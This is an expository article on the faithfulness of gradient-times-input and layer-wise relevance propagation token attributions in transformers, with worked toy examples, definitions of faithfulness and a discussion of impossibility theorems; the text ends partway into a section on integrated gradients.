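# Faithfulness of gradient-times-input and relevance-propagation token attributions in transformers

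## How a transformer turns tokens into an output, and what a token score is

Token attribution methods give each token in a language model's input a number for how much it contributed to the output. A token is a word or a fragment of a word, and the model is nearly always a transformer, the type of neural network behind current chatbots. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes an attribution method as distributing credit or blame for a single prediction among the parts of the input.

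Two closely related families of methods score tokens by working backward through the network. Gradient times input (GI) multiplies each token's vector by the output's sensitivity to that vector. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides the output among the parts of each layer in turn until it reaches the tokens. Both methods take little compute, and their scores can be shown by shading each word according to its importance. Whether the scores are faithful, meaning that they reflect what the model used to produce its output, is harder to establish and depends on details of the transformer.

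### From a sentence to a logit

Take "My grandma makes the best apple pie.", the example with which Phuong and Hutter (2022), in *Formal Algorithms for Transformers*, explain tokenization, the cutting of text into units from a fixed vocabulary. With single characters as units the sentence has 36 tokens, and with whole words it has 7. Characters make sequences very long, while a vocabulary of whole words has no entry for a new word. Models in practice therefore use word segments: a common word has a token to itself and a rarer one breaks up, so that "grandma" might come out as "grand" and "ma". The tokenizer also adds special tokens, such as a marker for the beginning of the text. (These markers are part of the input, so they receive scores like everything else.)

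Suppose the input stops at "apple" and the model has to predict the next token. The network begins with a table lookup. Every vocabulary entry has its own vector, a list of numbers learned in training. The list had 512 numbers in the original transformer, which Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, built for translation. These vectors carry no word order, so GPT-2 and BERT, two widely studied early models, add a second vector that depends only on the position $t$:

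$$e_t = W_E[x_t] + W_P[t]$$

The sum is the token's input embedding, the vector that enters the first layer, and attribution methods trace the output back to it. Many newer models, including Llama, instead encode position by rotating certain vectors inside every attention layer by an angle that depends on position. *Revisiting LRP* (Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues, 2025) describes this scheme in detail. In these models, the input embedding represents only the token, without its position.

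From here on the network holds one vector per token and updates all of them layer by layer. Attention is the step that moves information between positions. The layer multiplies each token's current vector by three learned matrices, which gives a query, a key and a value. To update the vector at "apple", it takes the dot product of that position's query $q$ with the key $k_t$ of each available token, divides by the square root of the key's length $d$, and applies softmax, a function that turns any list of numbers into positive weights adding up to 1:

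$$\alpha_t = \frac{\exp(q \cdot k_t/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_u \exp(q \cdot k_u/\sqrt{d})}, \qquad \text{output} = \sum_t \alpha_t v_t$$

If the scaled products for three tokens were 2, 1 and 0, the weights would be about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the output would be the weighted average of the three value vectors $v_t$. Each layer runs several of these calculations in parallel, called attention heads, each with its own matrices. The original transformer had eight heads per layer. In GPT-style models, each position attends only to itself and earlier positions, whereas in BERT it attends to the whole sentence.

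A token can thus affect the result both through its value vector, which enters the average, and through its key and query, which help set the weights. *XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake and colleagues, 2022) bases its analysis on this double dependence, and the main versions of LRP for transformers differ in how they treat the weights.

The layer adds the heads' output to the vector that came in, which is called a residual connection. A feed-forward block then processes each position separately. One matrix expands the vector (from 512 to 2,048 numbers in the original model), a nonlinear function such as ReLU sets the negative numbers to zero, and another matrix shrinks the result to the vector's previous size. The layer adds this to the running vector too. It also normalizes each token's vector, after each block in the original design and before it in most later ones. Normalization subtracts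 the mean of the vector's numbers, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and offset. A simpler variant, RMSNorm, skips the subtraction. Because of the division, doubling every number in the vector leaves the normalized vector practically unchanged, which causes problems for gradients.

After the last layer, the model takes the vector at the final position, here "apple", and computes its dot product with a learned vector for each vocabulary entry. Each product is a logit, the raw score of a possible next token, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Adding 5 to every logit would leave the probabilities unchanged, so a single logit has no absolute scale (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024, *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*). A classifier differs mainly in this final step and has one logit per class. It typically passes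 the vector of a special classification token, or an aggregate over all tokens, through a linear layer and softmax (*Principles of Robot Autonomy*, 2026).

Ferrando and colleagues stress that the logit is a sum of contributions from the model's components, because the vector at the last position is its original embedding plus everything the heads and feed-forward blocks added to it. But there is no unique way to divide the logit among the input tokens, because each component's contribution depends on earlier ones through softmax, the nonlinear function and the normalization. An attribution method therefore needs a rule for splitting the combined effects of those operations among the tokens.

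Newer models keep this basic structure. In *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison*, Raschka (2025) compares open models up to 2026 with GPT-2 and finds them structurally similar, though they use rotary positions, share key and value matrices across several heads, and have different activation functions. The larger change is the mixture of experts, in which a router sends each token through a few of many feed-forward blocks. DeepSeek V3, for example, uses 9 of 256 experts per module at a time. The router adds another operation that needs an attribution rule.

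### What a gradient is, and why one backward pass is enough

To explain an output, we first choose a single number to explain, called the explained output $f$. It could be the logit of "pie", its probability, or the logit of "pie" minus the logit of "tart". The gradient of $f$ with respect to a token's embedding is a list with one entry for each number in the embedding. Each entry is the rate at which $f$ changes when the corresponding number changes very slightly and everything else stays fixed. If an entry is 0.3, raising that number by 0.01 raises $f$ by about 0.003.

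Measuring these rates by trial would be slow. Seven tokens with 512 numbers each would take more than 3,500 runs of the model. Backpropagation, the algorithm that also drives training, obtains all of them in one sweep from the output down to the input. If a layer turns numbers $a_i$ into numbers $b_k$, and the sweep has already produced $g_k$, the derivative of $f$ with respect to each $b_k$, the chain rule supplies the rest:

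$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial a_i} = \sum_k g_k\,\frac{\partial b_k}{\partial a_i}$$

The only new derivatives at each step are the layer's own, $\partial b_k / \partial a_i$. The tokens "grand" and "best" both influence the output through the same upper layers, so the sweep processes those layers once for all tokens. At the bottom, it gives a gradient for each embedding.

The small amount of computation required is a large part of these methods' appeal. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, report that GI and two versions of LRP each need one forward and one backward pass. Leave-one-out, the obvious alternative, removes each token in turn, runs the model again and records the change in $f$, so a thousand-token document needs a thousand extra runs. However, GI and LRP need a new backward pass for each output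 explained, for example when switching from "pie" to "tart".

The gradient also describes only the effect of tiny changes to a vector, which is narrower than what people usually want to know. For example, readers don't usually want to know what would happen if "apple" were 1% less apple-like. Arras and colleagues point out that gradient-based methods explain the derivatives of the logit, not the logit itself.

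### From hundreds of numbers to one score

A token score is the signed number that a method assigns to one input token when explaining a particular output. GI computes it by multiplying each number in the token's embedding by the matching entry of the gradient and adding up the products. For example, if an embedding had only three numbers, (0.5, −1, 2), and the gradient were (0.4, 0.3, 0.1), the products would be 0.2, −0.3 and 0.2, and the token's score would be 0.1. LRP uses different rules to produce a value for each dimension of the token's embedding, but it usually also adds these values up to get the score.

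The sign of a token's score is meant to show whether the token pushes the explained output up or down. In "The food was not good", with the logit of the class "positive" as the explained output, one would expect "good" to have a positive score and "not" a negative one. The two words should roughly swap signs when the explained output is the logit of "negative".

Summing across dimensions is one of several ways to get a token score. Ferrando and colleagues describe the common practice of taking the length of the gradient vector, which measures sensitivity and can never be negative. Bakish and colleagues add up only the positive dimensions in their variant of LRP, which would change the score in the small example above from 0.1 to 0.4. The plain sum lets dimensions cancel, so a token with large positive and negative values can score near zero. Sarpong and Commey argue that no attribution method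 is free of assumptions, and the choice of how to combine dimensions is one such assumption.

Token scores that are plain sums can be added to score larger pieces of text. Arras and colleagues call such scores additive, meaning that the values for single dimensions add up to a token's score, and token scores add up to a word's. If "grand" has a score of 0.5 and "ma" has −0.1, "grandma" has 0.4. Phrases and sentences can be scored the same way, which helps with long documents, where inspecting a thousand separate numbers would be tedious.

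### What people use the scores for

People often use token scores to debug models. Bau Lab's *Week 7*, a university course page on attribution, gives the example of a model that continues "The key to the cabinets" with "are". A high score on "cabinets" would suggest that the model matched the verb to the wrong noun. To illustrate bias, the page uses the translation of "The doctor asked the nurse to help" into Italian, which marks gender. The scores might show which English words led to the gendered forms. Ali and colleagues consider higher-stakes uses, such as models that support recruiting, where an explanation could help check whether a decision depends on membership of a protected group.

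Attribution methods are also used to search for shortcuts, which are cues that correlate with the right answer in the training data but have nothing to do with the task. For example, a film-review classifier might rely on a director's name. The methods have a mixed record at this. Ferrando and colleagues cite work in which they showed limited capacity to reveal shortcuts that the investigators did not already know about. The methods also disagree with one another. Sarpong and Commey report that when Krishna and colleagues compared six attribution methods on four tasks, the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Someone auditing a recruiting model could therefore easily reach a different verdict by using a different method.

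### A short history

Both families of methods came to language models from image classification. Simonyan and colleagues popularized gradient maps, known as saliency maps, around 2014, and Bach and colleagues introduced LRP in 2015 to compute how much single pixels contribute to a classifier's decision. GI was developed in the same years. In 2017 Arras and colleagues applied LRP to recurrent networks, the main text models before transformers. In an early application to transformers, *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (Voita et al., 2019) used LRP to rank attention heads in a translation model, stopping the backward pass before it reached the input tokens. In 2020 Atanasova and colleagues included GI in a comparison of explanation methods for text classifiers, some of them transformers. In 2022 Ali and colleagues showed where GI fails in a transformer and proposed rules that hold attention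 weights and normalization factors constant. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat et al., 2024) also propagates relevance through the attention weights, using about as much compute as a single backward pass.

### Why attention weights did not settle the matter

Separate attribution methods might seem unnecessary, because a transformer already computes attention weights that add up to 1 over the tokens and could be read as token scores. Vaswani and colleagues suggested that self-attention might make models more interpretable, and they showed heads whose weights seemed to follow sentence structure.

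In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) compared attention weights with gradient-based and leave-one-out scores on a range of language tasks, and found no consistent correlation with either. They also shuffled the weights, and searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that kept the output nearly the same. They found many such alternatives, according to *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023). In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) altered the attention weights inside trained text classifiers and observed how the predictions changed. Larger weights did go with larger effects in some respects, but in many cases a ranking by gradients predicted the effects better than the size of the weights did.

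These results are less conclusive than the first title makes them sound. A mismatch with gradients counts against attention only if the gradient scores are right, and those are also in doubt. The comparison with leave-one-out is a more independent check. Wiegreffe and Pinter objected in 2019 that the experiments did not rule out attention as an explanation in general, and they proposed four tests for when it might serve as one. Bastings and Filippova review the dispute in *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) and point out that most of it concerned small recurrent classifiers with a single attention mechanism.

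For transformers, the stronger case against raw attention weights comes from the architecture. By the upper layers, the vector at the position of "best" already contains information from "grandma" and "makes", so a large weight on that position doesn't identify an input word. Abnar and Zuidema's attention rollout multiplies the weights across layers to follow this mixing, though Ferrando and colleagues note criticism of its simple assumptions. Weights also don't reflect the size of the vectors they multiply. A weight of 0.6 on a value vector close to zero contributes almost nothing. Weights are never negative, so they cannot distinguish a word that raises a logit from one that lowers it. They also don't depend on which output is being explained, so the weights for "My grandma makes the best apple" are the same for the logit of "pie" as for the logit of "tart".

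## What it means for a token score to be faithful

The studies of attention weights compared the weights with gradients and leave-one-out scores. Choosing these for comparison assumes some idea of what a correct token score would be, and researchers don't agree on one.

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausible explanations, which convince people, from faithful ones, which accurately reflect how the model reached its prediction. For the film-review classifier that relies on a director's name, a heat map that highlights "moving" and "wonderful" would be plausible but unfaithful. A heat map that highlights the name would be faithful, even though it would look wrong. Jacovi and Goldberg worry most about explanations that are plausible but unfaithful. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along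 with an explanation, and assumes the explanation shows how the model reached its prediction.

An explanation can be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. People using it would make better decisions because the nicer-looking explanations accompany the correct answers, but the highlighted tokens have nothing to do with the model's computation. They conclude that a test of faithfulness should not rely on people's opinions of the explanations. It shouldn't rely on human-labelled correct answers either, since a model's mistakes need faithful explanations too.

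This still leaves "how the model reached its prediction" undefined. For a single number per token, the phrase could mean at least three things.

### Sensitivity, removal and shares

A score could measure local sensitivity, which is what the gradient gives.

It could instead measure the effect of removing the token, which is the leave-one-out (LOO) score:

$$\text{LOO}_i = f(x) - f(x_{\setminus i})$$

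where $x_{\setminus i}$ is the input without token $i$. "Without" might mean deleting the token, putting a mask token in its place or setting its embedding to zero, and these can give different scores. You, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, use LOO as the reference for judging other methods, partly because it depends only on what the model outputs.

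A score could instead be a token's share of the output, in which case the scores must add up to $f(x)$. LRP is designed to produce scores of this kind.

GI mixes these ideas. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, point out that it implicitly compares the input with zero. It takes the slope at the actual input and assumes that the slope stays the same all the way to zero, so it is a linear estimate of a removal effect. The estimate is exact for a linear function such as $2x_1 + 3x_2$, where GI, removal and shares all give 2 and 3 at (1, 1). The three no longer all agree once inputs interact.

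### Two functions to check by hand

In the following examples, each input is a single number instead of an embedding, and removing an input means setting it to zero.

For $f = x_1 x_2$ at (2, 3), the output is 6. The gradient is 3 for $x_1$ and 2 for $x_2$. Removing either input brings the output to zero, so the leave-one-out (LOO) scores are 6 and 6, which add up to twice the output. Splitting the output equally would give each input 3. A phrase like "hot dog" might work this way in a model that predicts whether a text is about food, since neither word has much effect alone.

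The function $f = \min(1, x_1 + x_2)$, a version of an example that Shrikumar and colleagues use, outputs 1 at (1, 1) because the sum, 2, exceeds the cap of 1. Small changes to either input have no effect, and neither does removing one input, because the other is enough to reach the cap. The gradient and LOO scores are therefore all zero, whereas an equal split would give each input one half. In a film review, "superb" and "brilliant" could have this relationship if either word alone is enough to make the classifier certain.

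| | $x_1 x_2$ at (2, 3) | $\min(1, x_1 + x_2)$ at (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 6 | 1 |
| Gradient | 3 and 2 | 0 and 0 |
| Drop when one input goes | 6 and 6 | 0 and 0 |
| Drop when both go | 6 | 1 |
| Rise when one input is added to nothing | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| Equal share | 3 and 3 | ½ and ½ |

Whether a score is faithful depends on the question it is taken to answer. For the product, 6 and 6 correctly describe how much the output would fall without each input, and someone who reads the equal share as that amount will be wrong by 3. But 6 and 6 can't be portions of an output of 6. For the capped sum, zero is the correct answer about removing one input, but it is badly misleading if a reader takes it to mean that the model ignored both. The product needs both inputs, while either one is enough for the capped sum, and two separate numbers don't express this, whichever method produces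 them.

Jacovi and Goldberg list the assumption, behind the use of heat maps as explanations, that different parts of the input contribute independently of each other. Both functions violate this assumption. Jacovi and Goldberg don't endorse it, and conclude only that heat maps can be faithful under certain circumstances.

The gradient and the removal effect agree for the capped sum, but they can differ. For example, the one-input function $f = \min(1, x)$ has a gradient of zero at $x = 2$, but removing the input lowers the output from 1 to 0. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan use this function in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) to argue that the gradient alone is not an adequate attribution.

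A problem with shares is that they depend on the rule chosen to divide the output. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at (1, 3), where the output is 1. Their method, Integrated Gradients, adds up the gradients along a straight line from a baseline input (here zero) to the actual input. It gives the whole output to $x_1$, because $x_1$ is the smaller number all along the line. The Shapley–Shubik method, from the economics of cost sharing, adds the inputs one at a time and averages each input's effect on the output over all the orders, which gives each input one half. Both sets of shares sum to the output, and Sundararajan and colleagues call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one to the other.

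### Should the scores add up to the output?

Conservation is the property that the scores $R_i$ add up to the explained output:

$$\sum_i R_i = f(x)$$

Completeness requires the token scores to add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, where $x'$ is a baseline input. If $f(x')$ is zero, this is the same as requiring them to add up to $f(x)$.

Sundararajan and colleagues defend completeness as a check that a method's accounting is reasonably comprehensive. They think it matters most when people use the model's output as a quantity, such as an insurance premium, and less when they only want the top label. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) adds that completeness gives meaning to the size and sign of a score. This is an advantage over a bare gradient, which is not in the same units as the output. If the scores sum to a premium of $600, a score of 60 means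 $60.

However, conservation constrains only the total. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), who introduced LRP in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, point out that a decomposition that conserves the output is neither unique nor guaranteed to be meaningful. Their counterexample works with any linear model. Suppose the output is 2, made up of a contribution of 5 from one input and −3 from another. One rule divides the 2 in proportion to the absolute sizes of the contributions, which gives scores of 1.25 and 0.75. The input that lowered the output now has a positive score. The scores 5 and −3 are obviously better, but both pairs add up to 2, so conservation can't be used to choose between them.

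There is also some doubt about what the scores should add up to. If they add up to a single logit, adding 5 to every logit raises their total by 5 without changing the model's probabilities. Completeness avoids this by making the scores add up to the difference between the logit and its value at a baseline, where the 5 cancels, but the total then depends on the baseline. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) considers completeness too restrictive, and shows that enforcing it without a baseline leads to a contradiction.

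In the two examples above, the LOO scores fail conservation because they add up to 12 and 0, while the outputs are 6 and 1. Yet they give the exact effect of removing each token on its own. Requiring conservation therefore means deciding that scores should be shares of the output, and a method that fails it, as GI does in transformers, could still be faithful in another sense.

### Should equal functions get equal scores?

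An attribution method is implementation invariant if it gives the same scores to any two networks that produce the same output for every possible input. Sundararajan and colleagues give two arguments for this property. First, attribution means assigning credit for the output to the inputs, without reference to the network's internals. Second, many different weights can compute the same function, and training may reach any of them by chance, so it would be undesirable for the explanation to depend on which.

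Gradients pass this test because they depend only on the function, and so does LOO. LRP fails it. In the counterexample that Sundararajan and colleagues give, both networks subtract 1 and then subtract $x_2$, but one subtracts the 1 after a ReLU and the other before it:

$$\text{ReLU}(\text{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \text{ReLU}(x_2)) \qquad \text{ReLU}(\text{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \text{ReLU}(x_2))$$

The two networks always produce the same output, which is 1 at (3, 1), but LRP gives them different scores. You, Zeng et al. prove a similar failure for the rule that a newer version of LRP applies to products inside attention.

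The argument for invariance is weaker if "faithful" means true to the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg find that many tests of faithfulness assume that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process, which is doubtful. *Same Function, Different Mechanism* (2026) describes two systems that do modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock face. One looks up a stored answer for every pair of numbers, and the other applies a single rule. Their answers and confidence are identical, but an explanation of mechanism should distinguish them, because changing one stored answer need not affect any other, while changing the rule affects many answers.

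A method could legitimately give different scores to a lookup table and a rule, but only if the difference in mechanism causes the difference in scores. This doesn't justify LRP's behavior in the ReLU example, where the scores change because of where a constant is subtracted. Few people would call that a difference in reasoning. It seems fair to count a failure of invariance against a method unless someone can show that the change in scores reflects an important difference in the computation.

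### Agreement and validity

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, replace the idea of a reasoning process with conditions that researchers can check. They define faithfulness relative to a chosen family of interventions, such as masking a token, and a tolerance $\xi$. The first condition, agreement, is that the scores predict the effect of every intervention in the family to within the tolerance:

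$$|\Delta f - \widehat{\Delta f}| \le \xi$$

Here $\Delta f$ is the actual change and $\widehat{\Delta f}$ is the change the scores predict. The second condition, validity, is that the model's training covered the altered inputs.

The choice of family makes a large difference, as the product $x_1 x_2$ at (2, 3) shows. If the family contains only single removals, scores of 6 and 6 agree perfectly, and equal shares of 3 and 3 miss by 3. If it also contains the removal of both inputs, and we predict its effect by summing the scores, 6 and 6 give a predicted drop of 12 when the real drop is 6. Scores of 4 and 4 then have the smallest worst-case error, missing by 2 on all three removals, although they match neither the removal effects nor the equal shares.

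Madsen and colleagues argue that gradients fail to match the effect of removing a token. A gradient predicts that effect only if the model is roughly linear all the way from the original input to the input without the token, and ordinary training does not encourage this. Removal methods can instead give invalid scores if the model was never trained on zero vectors or out-of-place mask tokens, because its output may then reflect the unfamiliar input more than the role of the missing token.

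They address this by training their own model, Steerling-8B, on text with randomly masked tokens, so that masked inputs resemble its training data. Most GPT-style models are not trained this way, and the definition is hard for them to meet. Validity probably varies from token to token. For example, deleting "very" from "a very good film" leaves ordinary English, while deleting "film" leaves an incomplete phrase.

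The tolerance $\xi$ makes faithfulness a matter of degree, as Jacovi and Goldberg had asked for. They thought strict faithfulness was nearly unattainable, because an explanation simplifies the model and the simplification will always fail on some inputs. Finding another counterexample to a method therefore achieves little. They suggested asking instead how faithful a method is for a particular model and task, or for a particular kind of input.

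### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Several theorems seem to show that faithful attribution is impossible, but each of them concerns a particular question and a particular set of methods.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, consider methods that are complete and linear. Linear here means if a model is a sum of separate functions, one per input, each input gets the score it would get from its own function alone. Integrated Gradients and SHAP, a popular method based on the same averaging idea as Shapley–Shubik, are both complete and linear. They ask whether someone who sees only the scores can tell how the model behaves near the input, for example whether raising an applicant's income would raise or lower the output.

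Even if a score satisfies completeness, we can't tell from its being positive whether raising the input slightly would increase or decrease the output. Suppose there is one input, with a baseline of 0 and an actual value of 1. The function $f(x) = x$ rises steadily from 0 to 1. Another function, $g$, rises from 0 to 2 at $x = 0.5$, then falls, passing through 1 at $x = 1$. Completeness requires a score of 1 for both, because $f(1) - f(0) = g(1) - g(0) = 1$. But raising the input slightly above 1 would increase $f$ and decrease $g$.

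Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for any two candidate behaviours near the input, the chances of correctly recognizing each one add up to at most 1 in the worst case, which is no better than a coin flip. The proof assumes continuous inputs, a baseline that includes points outside the neighbourhood, and a model that could be any function from a rich class that includes piecewise linear functions. Neural networks of reasonable size form such a class.

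SHAP and Integrated Gradients satisfy both of the theorem's requirements, but satisfying them doesn't help with questions about local behaviour. Sarpong and Commey's summary of the result, that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once, is therefore not quite accurate.

The theorem is about the worst case, and attributions might be more reliable on trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this with small networks on five tabular and three image datasets, but not on text. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed about as well as guessing in almost all cases. Plain gradients and two other local methods sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method clearly beat guessing on images.

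Despite this result, all the methods still work on linear models, and the gradient is always reliable for sufficiently small changes. Querying the model repeatedly is also still an option. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that for ten features, and a model whose output can't change faster than its input, about 20,000 evaluations would detect a dependence on those features over 90% of the time with no false alarms. They recommend defining the task precisely and measuring the answer directly. LOO does this by measuring what happens when one token is missing.

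The theorem doesn't directly cover GI or LRP. GI isn't complete, because for $x_1 x_2$ at (2, 3) it gives scores of 6 and 6, which sum to 12 when the output is 6. LRP scores depend on how the network is built, while the theorem assumes that scores depend only on the function. But the example with one input applies to any method that conserves the output, since such a method must give a score of 1 in both cases.

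A more recent theorem with a similar name concerns the overall importance of features across retrained models. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proves that when input features are correlated, no ranking of them can be at once faithful to the model, stable when the model is retrained, and complete in the sense of ranking every feature. If two features carry nearly the same information, one training run may rely on the first and the next run on the second. Averaging over many trained models solves the problem, but the resulting ranking contains ties. The theorem doesn't prevent a token score from being faithful to one fixed model on one sentence, but such a score may reflect only one training run and be a poor guide to the task in general.

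The theorem closest to the toy examples is in *Sum-of-Parts* (You, Qu and colleagues, 2023). It concerns how well one score per input can predict the effect of removing every possible subset of inputs, when the prediction for a subset is the sum of its scores. For a product of several inputs that are all 1, no set of scores gets every subset right. In computations for up to 20 inputs, the smallest possible total error grew exponentially with the number of inputs. The paper describes this as a problem of correlated features, but in the proofs the difficulty comes from features that multiply each other.

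The number of subsets also grows exponentially, so the average error is modest. At 20 inputs, the minimum total error is about 185,000 over roughly a million subsets, or 0.18 per subset for an output of 1. But the errors are very uneven. Giving each input a score of 0.1 achieves this minimum, yet it predicts that removing any one input will lower the output by 0.1, when the output actually drops to zero.

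For $x_1 x_2$ at (2, 3), the same analysis gives removal scores of 6 and 6 a total error of 6 over the three possible removals, all from removing both inputs together. Equal shares of 3 and 3 also have a total error of 6, with 3 from removing each input alone. No pair of scores has a lower total error, so this measure ranks the two pairs equally.

You, Qu and colleagues show that the errors disappear if groups of inputs can have their own scores. A polynomial with $m$ terms needs at most $m$ groups. For the product, one group containing both inputs, with a score of 6, correctly predicts what happens when either or both are removed. GI and LRP give a phrase only the sum of its tokens' scores, which is a different quantity. In this example, the removal scores of the two inputs add up to 12, while the group's score is 6.

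## Gradient times input, and why it fails inside a transformer

Gradient times input (GI) gives the token at position $t$ the score

$$R_t = e_t \cdot \nabla_{e_t} f$$

which is the dot product of its embedding $e_t$ and the gradient of the explained output $f$ with respect to that embedding. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) is an early source for the method, and researchers still use it on large language models. For example, *ABLE* (2026), a way of comparing language models through their attributions, uses GI by default to score every token of a question for each possible answer. The reasons given are that GI is cheap and that its simple form makes it easier to analyze.

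There are two useful ways to read the formula. The first is as the linear estimate of a removal effect that Shrikumar and colleagues describe:

$$f(x) - f(x_{e_t = 0}) \approx e_t \cdot \nabla_{e_t} f$$

In the terms of *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021), GI is a first-order Taylor attribution with zero as the baseline. A first-order estimate uses only the slope, so it ignores curvature and interactions between inputs.

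The second reading follows from the chain rule. If we multiply the token's embedding by a number $k$, which changes its length but not its direction, the derivative of $f$ with respect to $k$ at $k = 1$ is $R_t$. Lengthening the embedding by 1% therefore changes $f$ by about $0.01 R_t$. The sum of all the token scores is the derivative when every embedding is multiplied by the same $k$. This reading makes most of the failures in transformers easier to see, because transformers contain operations whose output doesn't depend on the length of their input vector.

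### Where the estimate is exact

GI is exact for a linear function. In *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) use a model that predicts someone's capital in ten years from two investments, $C = 1.05x_1 + 10x_2$. The gradients are 1.05 and 10, whatever the amounts. For investments of 100,000 and 5,000, the GI scores are 105,000 and 50,000, which is how much the prediction would fall without each one. GI therefore ranks the first investment higher, even though its gradient is smaller. Ancona and colleagues call the gradient a local attribution, and use "global" for methods that describe an input's effect relative to a baseline.

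Networks built from linear layers and ReLU, without added constants (biases), come close to this ideal. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019) prove in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* that the GI scores of such a network always add up to its output. This is because multiplying every input by a positive number multiplies the output by the same number. A 1% increase in all the inputs raises the output by 1%, so the scores must sum to $f(x)$.

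However, GI scores can add up to the output and still misstate the effect of removing an input. For example, $\text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ outputs 2 at (3, 1), and the GI scores are 3 and −1, which add up to 2. Removing $x_2$ raises the output by 1, matching its score. But removing $x_1$ lowers the output by only 2, although its score is 3, because ReLU's output can't go below zero.

Biases also contribute to the output, and GI omits their contribution. Srinivas and Fleuret recover the full output by multiplying each bias by its gradient and adding the products to the GI total. The omitted part can be large in practice. They observed that the constants inside batch normalization, a layer common in image models, are often much larger than the ordinary biases.

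In networks whose only nonlinearity is ReLU, GI also gives the same scores as the basic rule of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). Ancona and colleagues prove this, as did *Not Just a Black Box* a year earlier. ReLU either passes a number on unchanged, with a slope of 1, or outputs zero, so multiplying by the slope, as GI does, gives the same result as passing back shares of the score, as LRP does. GI and basic LRP were therefore nearly interchangeable for many older image classifiers. The two families give different scores only when a network uses other operations, and transformers use several.

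### Flat stretches and jagged ones

When a function levels off, its gradient is zero or close to it, and so is the GI score. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with $\log(1 + e^z)$, a smooth version of ReLU. Suppose that "not" contributes −10 to $z$ and the rest of the sentence contributes 5, so that $z = -5$ and the output is about 0.007. Without "not", $z$ would be 5 and the output about 5.007. The word therefore lowers the output by 5, but GI gives it a score of only −0.067 because the slope at $z = -5$ is 0.0067.

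To address this, Pramanik and colleagues measure curvature as well as slope. In this example, that would help only a little, because the second-order term raises the estimated effect from 0.07 to about 0.4, still far from 5. It wouldn't help at all for the capped function $\min(1, x)$ at $x = 2$, where the curvature is also zero. Their full method also masks each token and measures how the predictions change, which detects such effects more directly but takes more computation than GI.

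A gradient can also be large without reflecting the input's effect on the output. The function $x + 0.1\sin(100x)$ stays within 0.1 of the line $y = x$, so when $x$ is near 1, setting it to 0 lowers the output by about 1. But the function's slope swings between −9 and 11 as $x$ changes by about 0.03, and the GI score swings with it. Slopes in deep networks can vary like this between neighboring inputs, which researchers call gradient shattering. *AttnLRP* attributes the noise in GI in deep models to this effect.

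It is less clear how much of GI's trouble on text comes from shattering. Arras and colleagues found GI heat maps for the language model Llama-3.2-1B very noisy. But *AttnLRP*, which uses LRP's basic rule for the linear layers of language models, reports no visible noise in these models, though it finds pronounced shattering in vision transformers. If depth alone caused the noise, that rule should produce it in language models too. GI's noise seems more likely to come largely from the operations that GI and LRP treat differently.

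### Gradient norms and unsigned products

The gradient norm is the length of a token's gradient vector. It leaves out the embedding and can't show whether the token pushes the output up or down. Arras and colleagues compute it by adding up either the absolute values of the vector's entries or their squares.

Some researchers use the name "gradient times input" for scores that have no sign either. Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, multiply each entry of the gradient by the matching entry of the embedding, as GI does, but then take either the length of the resulting vector or the average of its absolute values. They follow earlier comparisons, including the one by Atanasova and colleagues in 2020. For the embedding (0.5, −1, 2) and gradient (0.4, 0.3, 0.1), the versions differ considerably:

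| Score | Value | Value when the gradient changes sign |
|---|---|---|
| GI as a plain sum | 0.10 | −0.10 |
| Average absolute product | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Length of the vector of products | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Length of the gradient | 0.51 | 0.51 |

When the explained output switches from "positive minus negative" to "negative minus positive", for example, the gradient changes sign, but only the plain sum changes sign with it. Results for "gradient times input" in one paper may therefore not apply to the method of the same name in another, and the difference becomes important once normalization is involved.

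### What integrated gradients adds

Integrated gradients copes with flat stretches because it takes gradients all along the line from a baseline $x'$ to the input:

$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)\,d\alpha$$

For $\min(1, x)$ at $x = 2$ with a baseline of zero, the slope is 1 from $x = 0$ to $x = 1$ and 0 from $x = 1$ to $x = 2$. The average slope is ½, and multiplying it by the input, 2, gives a score of 1, which equals the whole output.

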